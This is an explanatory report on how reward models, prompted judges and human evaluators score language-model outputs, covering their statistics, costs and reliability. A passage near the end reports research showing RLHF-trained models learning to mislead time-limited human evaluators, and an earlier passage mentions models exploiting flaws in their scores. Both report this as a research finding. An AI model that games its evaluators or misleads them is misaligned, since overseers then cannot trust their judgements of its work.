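# Reward-model scoring and human evaluation of aligned language models: cost, reliability and how to combine them

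## What do a reward model and a human evaluator each measure?

Large language models first learn to predict the next word or word fragment across a vast collection of documents. Developers then train them further to give answers people want, a process known as alignment. To check whether this training worked, developers can ask people to judge the answers, or they can score the answers with a reward model, a second model trained to predict how much people would prefer a given answer. A reward model is faster and cheaper than human evaluation, but it repeats its own mistakes, and scoring more answers does not correct them.

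The reward model usually exists already, because the standard alignment method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), needs one. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) described the process for summaries of Reddit posts. People picked the better of two summaries, a reward model learned to predict their picks, and the researchers then trained the language model to write summaries that earned high rewards. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) extended the method to instructions more generally. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked responses for 33,000. In the last stage, the reward model supplied the feedback on 31,000 prompts without human labels.

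RLHF is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers also train models on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to specify. A person or a model has to judge those qualities because there is no correct answer to check them against.

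### From comparisons to a score

To build a reward model, developers typically take a language model and replace the layer that would choose the next word with a small one that outputs a single number. The input is a prompt together with a response, and the number is the reward. People do not supply such numbers themselves. They supply choices between responses to the same prompt, so training needs a rule that connects two rewards to one choice. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

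P(people prefer response 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

With r₁ = 2 and r₂ = 1 the probability is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a gap of three gives 0.95.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the preferred response. In the case above, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose response 1 and 1.31 if the person chose response 2, so the model is penalized much more for a confident error than for a confident success. To gather pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields six pairs from four responses and 36 from nine.

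The Bradley–Terry formula can be derived from a theory of choice that economists used long before language models. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the theory. Each response has a fixed worth, a person perceives that worth with some random error, and the person picks whichever response looks better. If the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the formula follows. The theory assumes that everyone shares one scale of worth, so it attributes all disagreement to random error. The model would therefore make the same predictions for two equally large groups of readers with opposite, stable tastes as for a single group choosing at random.

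The Bradley–Terry formula also uses the probabilities of some choices to determine others, which is perhaps too strict because people's actual choices need not fit the formula. For example, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) note in *Preference learning made easy* that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, the formula requires that they prefer A to C with probability of about 0.778.

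The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes nothing, and a reward of 3.2 has no meaning on its own. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. A high reward also does not show that an answer is correct. Lambert points out that the preferred response in a pair may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

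A reward model predicts which of two responses a particular group of people would choose under particular instructions, which is narrower than measuring quality. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their system reflects the preferences of their labellers and researchers rather than human values at large. They also asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Even a reward model that predicted the training choices perfectly would therefore have failed to predict the evaluation choices wherever the two sets of priorities conflicted.

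### Prompted judges and reward models that reason

A prompted judge does a similar job, but it is a general language model given written instructions to grade a response or compare two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the approach its common name, LLM-as-a-judge. Its comparison prompt listed criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, told the judge to ignore the order and length of the answers, and asked for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. The paper also described a version that scores one answer at a time and another that supplies a reference solution. Scoring single answers avoids comparing pairs, whose number grows rapidly as models are added, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

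*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a prompted judge as a function that takes the item being evaluated and a supplied context and returns a verdict. In practice, the context sets a judge apart from a reward model, because anyone can change the judge's criteria by rewriting the prompt, while changing a reward model's criteria requires collecting new comparisons and retraining. But the prompt does not fit the judge to a body of human choices, so the judge's agreement with people depends on what the underlying model learned in training, which often included RLHF.

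Some newer reward models combine features of these designs. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a model that reads a prompt and two responses, reasons at length in writing, then names the better response, with no ties allowed. It produces text, as a prompted judge does, but it was trained to give verdicts, with a reward of +1 for naming the right response and −1 otherwise. The larger version did better on reasoning questions and slightly worse on chat than a comparison model trained on the same pairs to answer without reasoning first. To rank more than two responses, the researchers ran tournaments of pairwise verdicts.

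This model was trained on roughly 420,000 pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, labelled 80,000 of them, and another 180,000 came largely from automatic checks of answers against known solutions. The model therefore partly predicts GPT-4o's choices and partly predicts correctness. Lambert notes that many developers now use prompted language models as judges to create preference data because human data is so expensive. A reward model trained on such data approximates the judgments of a language model, which in turn approximate those of people.

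### How people evaluate

Human evaluation takes several forms, which do not all measure the same thing. In a pairwise choice, a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks the better. Some interfaces allow a tie. Others ask how strong the preference is, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". A scale with an even number of steps has no midpoint, so it forces a choice. Ouyang and colleagues, who trained InstructGPT, used pairwise preference as their main measure and compared every model with the same baseline. In a direct comparison, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

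With a rating scale, an evaluator judges each response by itself. The same contractors rated each response's overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed the instruction, made up facts or gave harmful advice. Unlike a pairwise choice, these ratings and answers show whether the preferred response was any good. Their weakness is that each rater has to apply their own standard consistently across responses.

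Expert review uses either format, but the evaluators are experts, who can catch errors that a general reader would miss. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes on answers to MT-bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. Expert studies are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executive decisions, acknowledges that another batch of evaluators would produce different numbers and that the results become harder to extend to newer models as the organisers lose access to the original experts.

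Public voting allows evaluation at scale, but with less control. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, visitors type any question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote before seeing the models' names. Zheng and colleagues gathered around 30,000 votes in the first month. Arena voters judge answers to their own questions, whereas hired labellers usually judge answers to someone else's, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that a labeller's reading of a prompt can differ from what its author meant. But Arena's voters are self-selected and choose what to ask, so the results reflect the preferences and questions of the people who take part.

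### Win rate, and two kinds of error

Most of these studies try to estimate an average of human judgments. For ratings, this is the mean score people would give. For pairwise choices, it is the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which people prefer one model's response to another's, with each tie counted as half a win.

Zhang and Ranganath give a mathematical argument for win rate. They require the result of any evaluation built on preference data to rise when people become more likely to prefer the model's response, and to weight every prompt and response by how often it occurs. They prove that, ignoring ties, only win rate meets both requirements, up to a rescaling of the individual preference probabilities. Accuracy on a stored set of response pairs fails the second requirement, because the model under test might almost never write those responses.

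Average reward, the easiest figure to get from a reward model, differs from win rate even when Bradley–Terry holds perfectly. Suppose a model beats its opponent by 4 reward points on one prompt and loses by 1 on another. Its average margin is 1.5 and its expected win rate is about 63%. A second model that leads the same opponent by 0.7 on both prompts has less than half the average margin but a win rate of about 67%. In an average of rewards, one large win can offset several narrow losses, but it can add no more than one win to the win rate.

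Whatever the target, nobody observes it directly. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, define a system's true quality as the average over infinitely many human judgements. A real study has a few hundred or a few thousand, and its result would change with a different sample. That spread is the variance of the estimate, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the gap between the average that an evaluator would report over endless samples and the true value. More scoring does nothing to reduce it. The mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance from the truth, combines the two:

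MSE = variance + bias².

Suppose people prefer each of two models half the time. An estimate from 100 independent human judgements is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so its mean squared error (MSE) is 25. An automatic evaluator that reports 54% on average has a bias of 4 points, which contributes 16 to its MSE. Over 10,000 pairs its standard deviation is only 0.5 points, so its MSE is 16.25, lower than that of the 100 human judgements. With 400 human judgements, the human MSE falls to 6.25, which is lower than the evaluator's. Running the evaluator on a million pairs would not change this, because its bias keeps its MSE from falling below 16.

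Wei and Jia found the same pattern in real data, though for older text metrics rather than reward models. Across 1,324 pairs of machine-translation systems, BERTScore, which compares a translation with a human reference, ranked the two systems differently from human evaluators about 10% of the time. Most of that error came from bias and little from sampling. Even so, some metrics were more accurate than human evaluation when there were few human judgements or the two systems were close in quality.

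In this analysis, people are unbiased by definition, because the truth is the average verdict of the same kind of judge. But if the labellers differ systematically from the users a developer cares about, human evaluation is biased too, and hiring more of the same labellers will not remove that bias.

### One job, two literatures

That analysis came from research on evaluation metrics, a field that people who build reward models seldom cite. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that both groups do the same job, building models that score generated text to match human judgement. Reward-model researchers use the score to train a language model, while metrics researchers use it to assess one. He sampled up to 300 papers per field per year from 2021 to 2025 and sorted the works they cited by keyword. Fewer than 10% of the citations were from one field to the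 other. The method is rough, but the pattern held from year to year.

He argues that this separation leads each field to rediscover the other's problems. Both metrics and reward models rely too heavily on superficial features of a text. In the 2010s, researchers who trained language models to maximise word-overlap metrics got disfluent text with high scores, an early case of the overoptimisation that later became a problem in RLHF.

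Gehrmann adds two small experiments, which support less than the paper's abstract suggests. The first tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on a task designed for reward models: picking the better of two translations of similar quality. It scored 86% on English-to-Chinese, ahead of GPT-4o's 80%, and came within a point of the best language model on English-to-German. It did much worse on translation into English, with 59% against 71% from German and 77% from Chinese. In the second experiment, a metric trained to judge whether a summary was faithful to its source had a correlation of 0.59 with human judgements, against 0.50 for the best language model. Both experiments compared the metrics with general language models prompted to act as judges. Neither included a reward model trained on human comparisons to output a score, so the results favour specialised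 training over prompting but don't show how metrics compare with that kind of reward model.

One argument against merging reward modeling and evaluation is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the same score both trains and grades a language model, any flaw in the score that the model learns to exploit during training will also raise its grade.

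### The running example

In a hypothetical comparison, models A and B each answer the same large set of prompts. People prefer A's response on 55% of the prompts and B's on the other 45%, so A's true win rate is 55%.

A reward model scores both responses to each prompt, and the higher-scoring response counts as its choice. The reward model agrees with people 85% of the time when they prefer model A's response, but only 60% of the time when they prefer model B's. This gap could arise if, for example, model A tends to write longer answers and the reward model scores long answers too highly.

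## What does each method cost in money, time and labour?

Human evaluation and reward-model scoring both take money and time, but they differ in how much of the cost is fixed. Fixed costs stay the same whether an evaluation covers 100 responses or 100,000, while marginal costs rise with each extra judgement. When people judge, the fixed costs are recruitment, training and written guidelines. The marginal costs are pay, repeated judgements and quality checks, and they usually make up most of the total. With a reward model, almost all the cost is fixed. The developer pays for human comparisons and a training run, and pays again when the model goes out of date, but each score costs a small fraction of a cent.

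Published prices are hard to compare because their units differ. A price may cover one person's choice between two responses, the combined verdict of three people, or the grading of a whole report.

### Paying people

A simple preference judgement often costs less than a dollar in wages. In a pilot for *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), people compared about 90 pairs of code samples an hour. At the study's rate of €14 an hour, each pair cost about €0.16. Asking for reasons cut the pace to six pairs an hour and raised the cost to €2.50 per pair, at a rate of about €15 an hour.

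*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, estimates that each human-labelled pair cost $0.10 to $0.70 and took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, so a company buying the same work might pay more. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per preference pair. It divides the crowdworker costs from a 2022 study, at least $60,000, by the number of samples, so the figure covers only labour.

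Wages also understate the price of a usable judgement, because some paid work has to be discarded. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested how well people and language models can tell whether "they" refers to one person or several. Its crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the answers of 23 of the 41 workers and still had to pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, whom the researchers had recruited more carefully, cost less, at $68.75 per 100.

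Quality checks and repeated judgements also add to the cost. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of answers about very long videos, had three people judge each pair. One sample in ten was a trivial question, and the researchers discarded all ratings from anyone who got one wrong. The work took 87 hours at an average of $8.23 an hour, or about $4.70 for each of the 152 pairs, even at low wages. The code study paid candidates €28 an hour for a 15-minute qualification test, so each candidate cost €7 before producing any data.

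Experts cost far more. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers assess AI-written legal work, giving 1,539 scores against detailed checklists and making 1,530 pairwise choices. The researchers valued this time at about $48,500, counting $1,000 an hour for lawyers from partner firms and $125 an hour for those who came through a data company. Many of the lawyers worked for free, so this is the value of their time, not what the study spent. The average is about $16 per judgement. Pairwise choices took less than half as long as checklist scores, so if the same mix of lawyers did both, a pairwise choice cost less than $11 and a checklist score more than $21. For oncologists, *Metric Match* (2026) cites a price of up to $500 an hour.

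### An expert panel and the next model

*EuroExec* shows how the labour grows when responses are long. The organisers screened CVs and interviewed candidates to find 47 experts, who wrote 413 questions about executive decisions. An automatic check rejected questions that were too easy, and the experts needed about 30 attempts on average to write one that passed. Two experts graded every response. Each expert took about five hours to grade the six responses to one question, so the grading alone took more than 4,000 hours. The organisers paid monthly stipends, not a fee per judgement. At an assumed $25 an hour, 4,000 hours would cost $100,000.

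When the organisers resampled their results, they found that 150 questions, which would have taken about 1,500 hours, would have been more than enough to rank the six models. However, they only learned this afterwards, and models closer in quality would have needed more questions.

Adding a seventh model later is harder. At the same pace, grading its answers would take about 690 hours for all 413 questions, or 250 hours for 150 of them. That is manageable if the original experts are still available. If they have left, their replacements' grades may not be comparable with the old ones, and the organisers may have to repeat the whole study. A developer who keeps a copy of a reward model can score old and new responses in exactly the same way, although the model may be less accurate on the newer ones.

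### Paying for automatic scores

Reward models are quick because they read a response once and output a number. Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026), in *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, timed a small one on a laptop. With the fastest software they tried, the median time to score a response was 19 milliseconds on the laptop's graphics processor (GPU). On its main processor, the median was between 336 and 629 milliseconds. At 19 milliseconds each, scoring two responses to each of 10,000 prompts would take about six minutes. Careless set-up can waste much of this speed. Padding every response in a batch to the same length cut the number of responses the GPU scored per second by about three quarters.

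Larger reward models need better hardware but are still fast if they output only a score. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports less than 0.1 seconds per task for such models with 70 billion parameters, and more than 10 seconds for reward models that first reason in writing. If a server with eight GPUs costs $24 an hour, a tenth of a second costs about $0.0007. Written reasoning costs more the longer it is. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites one test in which a model that reasons in writing took five times as long as one that only scores, and another in which such a model produced about 900 tokens (words or word fragments) while the model it was compared with produced one.

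Prompted judges also write, and their owners charge by the token. Using the terms that *SP^2DPO* (2026) lists, the bill is

cost = items × calls per item × retries × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price),

where "retries" is a multiplier of at least one for calls that fail. In Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, the listed price of GPT-5.4 is $2.50 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Suppose it compares 1,000 pairs of responses, sees each pair in both orders, and reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 each time. With no retries, the bill is $16.50. If it writes 3,000 tokens each time, the bill is $97.50.

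Running the judge several times and averaging its scores makes it more accurate but costs more. Lail and Markham found that eight repeats cost only about five times as much as one, because the provider charged for the input only once. A smaller model with eight repeats and one extra sentence of instructions matched the larger model's eight-repeat accuracy at about a quarter of the cost.

Three studies report what people and a prompted model each cost for the same kind of item. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), they labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), they checked whether a model's written reasoning about an image was well grounded. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), they marked which aspects of something a text praised or criticised.

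| Unit | People | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| One comment labelled for hate speech | $0.083 (one label) | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| One piece of reasoning checked | $0.60 (three people) | $0.017 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| One text labelled for sentiment | £0.41 (three people) | $0.0025 (self-hosted model) to $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

The $0.60 estimate assumes one minute per person at $12 an hour and leaves out recruitment and training. Automatic judgement is not always cheap. In the last row, an expensive model that processes 10,000 tokens per text costs about two-thirds as much as three crowdworkers. Two of the three tasks were labelling rather than judging responses, so the table is only a rough guide to the price of a preference judgement.

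The gap between automated and human evaluation widens when outputs are long. For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a prompted judge graded 2,304 research reports for $629, or about $0.27 per report. The human check covered 12 reports but needed nearly 7,400 labels from annotators with PhD-level expertise, because two people assessed every criterion independently and a third settled their disagreements.

Some newer evaluators, called decision models, choose from a fixed set of answers and give a probability for each, without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared them with prompted judges in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. For 5,003 checks, each of one response against one criterion, a decision model called Jev cost $0.063 and took 29 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, a prompted judge, cost about $20 and took 16 minutes. The prompted judges were significantly more accurate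 than Jev in only 4 of 27 comparisons. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) reports a similar cost gap for finding the first mistake in a long task. Claude Sonnet 5 cost $10.70 to $27.20 per 1,000 tasks, against $0.06 to $0.73 for a decision model.

These are the prices customers pay, which may differ from the cost of running the model. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* makes this point and gives no dollar figure for its language models.

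### What precision costs

If each judgement concerns a different prompt, the standard error of a win rate p from n judgements is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

If p = 0.55, it takes about 620 human judgements to get a standard error of two percentage points. Halving the error to one point takes four times as many, or about 2,475. At $0.50 per judgement, the cost rises from $310 to about $1,240. At $11, the upper estimate for a lawyer's pairwise choice, it rises from about $6,800 to $27,000. An expert would need about 1 hour 40 minutes to read and grade two responses as long as EuroExec's, so 620 comparisons would take more than 1,000 hours.

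Comparing two models costs more when they are close in quality, because it takes more judgements to tell them apart. With 620 judgements, A's lead of five percentage points over an even split is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly clear evidence. A lead of one point would need about 15,600 judgements to be equally clear.

If new prompts are free, asking three people about each prompt is an inefficient way to increase precision. Suppose half the variance in the running example comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between people judging the same prompt. One judgement on each of 620 prompts then gives a standard error of two points, while three judgements on each of about 207 prompts give 2.8 points for the same money. Repeated judgements are still useful for finding careless workers and measuring how much people disagree.

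At roughly $0.001 per pair, a reward model can score 10,000 pairs for about $10, which is enough to bring the standard error below half a percentage point. But in the running example, its estimate would be near 65% instead of 55% because the model is biased towards A's responses.

### When does a reward model repay its cost?

Suppose for now that a developer would accept the reward model's verdict in place of a person's. The reward model has then paid for itself after

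fixed cost ÷ (human price per comparison − reward-model price per comparison)

comparisons. The main fixed cost is training data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gives an example with a $50,000 budget, which buys 100,000 human-labelled pairs at $0.50 each. Alternatively, the developer could buy 50,000 human labels and spend the other $25,000 on cheaper machine-made ones. (The example is a little optimistic. Its 500,000 machine-labelled pairs at $0.05 would use up that $25,000 and leave nothing for the several million further pairs it also includes.)

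A developer who buys 50,000 human-labelled pairs at an assumed $0.50 each spends $25,000. Wang and colleagues' score-only reward models took about 30 hours to train on an eight-GPU server, which costs $720 at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour. Another 2,000 human judgements to check the result cost $1,000, bringing the total to $26,720. If human comparisons cost $0.50 each and reward-model comparisons cost $0.001, the developer recovers that total after about 53,500 comparisons, or 86 evaluations of 620 judgements each.

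| Situation | Fixed cost | Saving per comparison | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reward model replaces people | $26,720 | $0.499 | 53,500 comparisons (86 evaluations) |
| Existing reward model replaces people | $1,000 | $0.499 | 2,000 comparisons (3 evaluations) |
| New reward model with machine-made data replaces people | $2,230 | $0.499 | 4,500 comparisons (7 evaluations) |
| New reward model replaces a prompted judge | $25,720 | $0.0155 | 1.7 million comparisons (2,700 evaluations) |

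In the first row, the break-even point is close to the number of training pairs because, when training labels and evaluation judgements cost the same, a reward model has to replace at least as many human judgements as it was trained on. It also has to do so before it needs retraining. If the developer retrains it from scratch every six months, breaking even at 86 evaluations means running more than three a week. A team that tests every version of a model might run that many, but a team that runs a few large evaluations a year would do better to pay human evaluators.

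The second row is more typical of developers who use RLHF, since they have already paid for a reward model and only need to check that it works for evaluation. The third row uses Banerjee and colleagues' price of about $0.01 for a pair in which one language model wrote the responses and another picked the better. When they trained language models directly on preferences, without a reward model, such data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness at every budget up to $1,000. But a prompted judge decided which trained models were better, so the result may be biased towards data that another prompted judge had labelled.

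The last row assumes that the prompted judge costs $0.0165 per pair, as in the GPT-5.4 example, and needs the same human check. Saving on judge fees is therefore a weak reason to train a reward model for evaluation alone. Reinforcement learning is a much better reason to train one, because it can require millions of scores.

All four rows favour automatic evaluators because they are based on the assumption that no further human judgements are needed. If a new reward model replaced only 30% of the 620 human judgements in each evaluation, it would save $93 per evaluation, minus about $10 for scoring 10,000 pairs. The model would then repay its cost after about 320 evaluations.

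### Delay and the burden on users

Human evaluation also slows development. The Skywork annotators, a team of fewer than 20, labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week over roughly nine months. At that pace, an evaluation of 620 judgements takes a day or two, but 50,000 training pairs take four to six months. The time also depends on who does the work. In the sentiment study, crowdworkers finished each batch within two days, while students working for course credit took several weeks. Using a small pilot to decide which outputs people should judge can add further delay because it requires a second round of annotation, as Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*.

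A two-day delay matters little before a major release, but it is a serious problem for a team that produces a new version every day, because the results arrive after the team has moved on. Such a delay would be impractical during reinforcement learning, since the language model cannot update until every response in the batch has a score.

Developers can avoid wages by asking their users for feedback, but the users then do the work unpaid. According to Interconnects' *Evaluations*, Chatbot Arena pays for the computing and gets usage and votes in return. If each vote takes 40 seconds, the pace of the code study, the 30,000 votes of the site's first month represent more than 300 hours of unpaid work. Users of an ordinary product get nothing extra for answering. If one person in 50 responds to a request for feedback, a developer has to interrupt people 31,000 times to collect 620 judgements,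 and those who respond may have different preferences from those who don't.

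## How reliable are human evaluators?

Developers check reward models against human judgements, but people often disagree with one another. In the studies OpenAI published in 2020 and 2022, two people comparing the same responses chose differently about a quarter of the time. Collecting more votes averages out some of the error behind these disagreements, but it does not remove mistakes that most people share.

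### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of judgements on which two evaluators give the same answer. It makes evaluators look better than they are, because two people who pick at random between two responses still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two evaluators would agree if each kept their own mix of answers but gave them without looking at the responses. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less than chance would produce.

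In the table, two evaluators compare 100 pairs of responses from models A and B. Both evaluators pick A equally often.

| Models | Both pick A | Both pick B | They differ | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | 40 | 40 | 20 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| A much better | 75 | 5 | 20 | 80% | 74.5% | 0.22 |

In the second row, each evaluator picks A 85% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. Raw agreement is the same in both rows, but kappa falls by almost two-thirds. B wins so rarely that the evaluators have few chances to show they can recognise a win for B, so the lower kappa does not mean they were less careful.

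Percent agreement and kappa also differ in real studies. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether five models' answers were correct. On average they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.61. The two measures differed most for the two models that answered correctly only 14% and 17% of the time.

Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, while Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha (α) handle more than two evaluators. For ratings, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of variation that comes from the responses rather than the people rating them. Researchers can also test whether evaluators agree with themselves, as *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) did by giving its annotators five questions twice. All these values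 depend on the scale and the mix of responses, so they can be compared only roughly between studies.

### How much do people agree about model outputs?

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF study, reported that its researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four outputs, against 25% for random guessing. They agreed with hired labellers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries. Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced their training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time when choosing between two responses. A second group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

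Zheng and colleagues found 81% agreement among their MT-bench evaluators, mostly graduate students, when they left out ties. With ties included, agreement on first answers was 63%. Random judges would agree 50% and 33% of the time, so the figures corrected for chance are about 0.62 and 0.45 on a scale like kappa's. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons but only 65% on the hardest, where one model had written both summaries. Agreement is therefore likely to fall as competing models become closer in quality.

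Published agreement figures can also look high because researchers have removed disagreements. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 pairs of responses. They collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, found weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39 in two similar datasets with the disagreements left in.

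Studies of newer models show just as wide a range of agreement. In *EuroExec*, two business experts' rankings of the same answers correlated at 0.34 to 0.43. Their scores on general qualities such as reasoning correlated at only 0.29, but their scores on checklists written for each question correlated at 0.52. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which tests whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers judged 900 responses. The alpha between each worker and the average of the others was 0.32.

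Evaluators who often disagree on single answers can still rank models consistently. EuroExec's ten harshest evaluators and its ten most lenient ranked the six models in the same order, except that the harsh group could not separate the top two. Individual differences had largely cancelled out over hundreds of answers. Whether they cancel out in other evaluations depends on why people disagree.

### Carelessness, taste and tasks that are too hard

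Some evaluators click without reading, and others make mistakes. The pronoun study discarded the answers of 23 of its 41 crowdworkers, but good recruitment keeps such problems rare. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people converse with pairs of models. They automatically monitored the participants for low effort and removed fewer than 1.6% of them.

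More votes do cure careless errors, provided that people make them independently. If each person is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%. For ratings, the corresponding rule is the Spearman–Brown formula. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), single ratings had an intraclass correlation of about 0.5. Averaging three ratings raises this to about 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula, and the researchers judged the averages reliable enough to use. The gain was smaller in the 2020 summarisation study, where taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Excluding the workers with the poorest agreement did not help, which suggests that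 carelessness was not the main cause of the disagreement.

Differences of taste are a more common cause of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues read pairs of responses on which annotators had clearly disagreed and assigned one or more causes to each pair. Length played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, formatting in 20% and 32%, vague prompts in 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. The researchers had to infer these causes from the text, and they agreed only moderately with one another (κ of about 0.6).

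More votes can show whether evaluators' preferences split 60–40 or 90–10, but they don't remove the disagreement. The result also depends on who votes. Petrova and colleagues found that a model's rank among 28 differed by an average of 2.8 places between age groups, 1.5 between political groups and 1.3 between ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55. The researchers work for Prolific, which recruits study participants and so benefits if the choice of participants matters. If a product's users are mostly over 55, more votes from people in their twenties would only make the estimate of younger people's preferences more precise.

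Experts can disagree just as persistently. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 model responses on eight factors. The intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, and agreement was worst on suicide and self-harm. On one factor alpha was −0.20, which is worse than chance. The raters differed in consistent directions, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Through interviews, the researchers traced these differences to clinical philosophies that prioritized safety, keeping the patient engaged or cultural context. A larger panel would give a more stable average, but that average could still be a compromise that no psychiatrist would defend. With only three raters, the study cannot show how common each philosophy is.

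Other disagreements arise because the task is too hard to check in the time allowed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer against a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Even before the model was trained with RLHF, evaluators misjudged more than 40% of the passage answers, where guessing would be wrong half the time, and 31% of the programs. After RLHF, they misjudged 48% to 59% of the passage answers, depending on the reward model, and 46% of the programs.

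Extra votes can make such errors worse. After one version of the training, evaluators accepted 70% of the wrong answers. If three people each accept a wrong answer with probability 0.7, their majority accepts it 78% of the time. More time, reference answers or the chance to run thorough tests would help more. The reference answers for the passage questions came from groups of people who had no time limit. The evaluators who checked programs typically wrote two or three simple tests for each, and a program can easily pass those but fail on harder inputs.

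### Disagreement limits accuracy

If people disagree about a pair of responses, no evaluator can predict every vote. Suppose a share q of people prefer the first response. The best prediction for any one vote is the majority's choice, which is right with probability max(q, 1 − q). Two randomly chosen people agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If q is 0.7 on every prompt, two people agree 58% of the time, and no predictor can be right more than 70% of the time.

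In practice q varies between prompts, and a study with two votes per prompt shows only the average agreement, a. Without ties, the highest possible accuracy then lies between

a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2.

For Ouyang and colleagues' 72.6% agreement, the highest possible accuracy for a reward model is between 73% and 84%. The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some prompts and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if every prompt divides them to the same degree. The reward model in the running example agrees with people on about 74% of prompts, which could be close to the best possible.

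An automatic evaluator can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. On MT-bench, Zheng and colleagues' GPT-4 judge agreed with people 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people. This does not show that the judge was better than they were, because an evaluator that always sides with the majority will match more votes than a person who is sometimes in the minority. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives a similar warning about comparing a prompted judge with the average of two experts, since averaging removes some of each expert's variation.

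The limit applies to predictors that have no information about who is voting. A predictor that used a particular voter's preference for short answers could exceed it.

### Mistakes that people share

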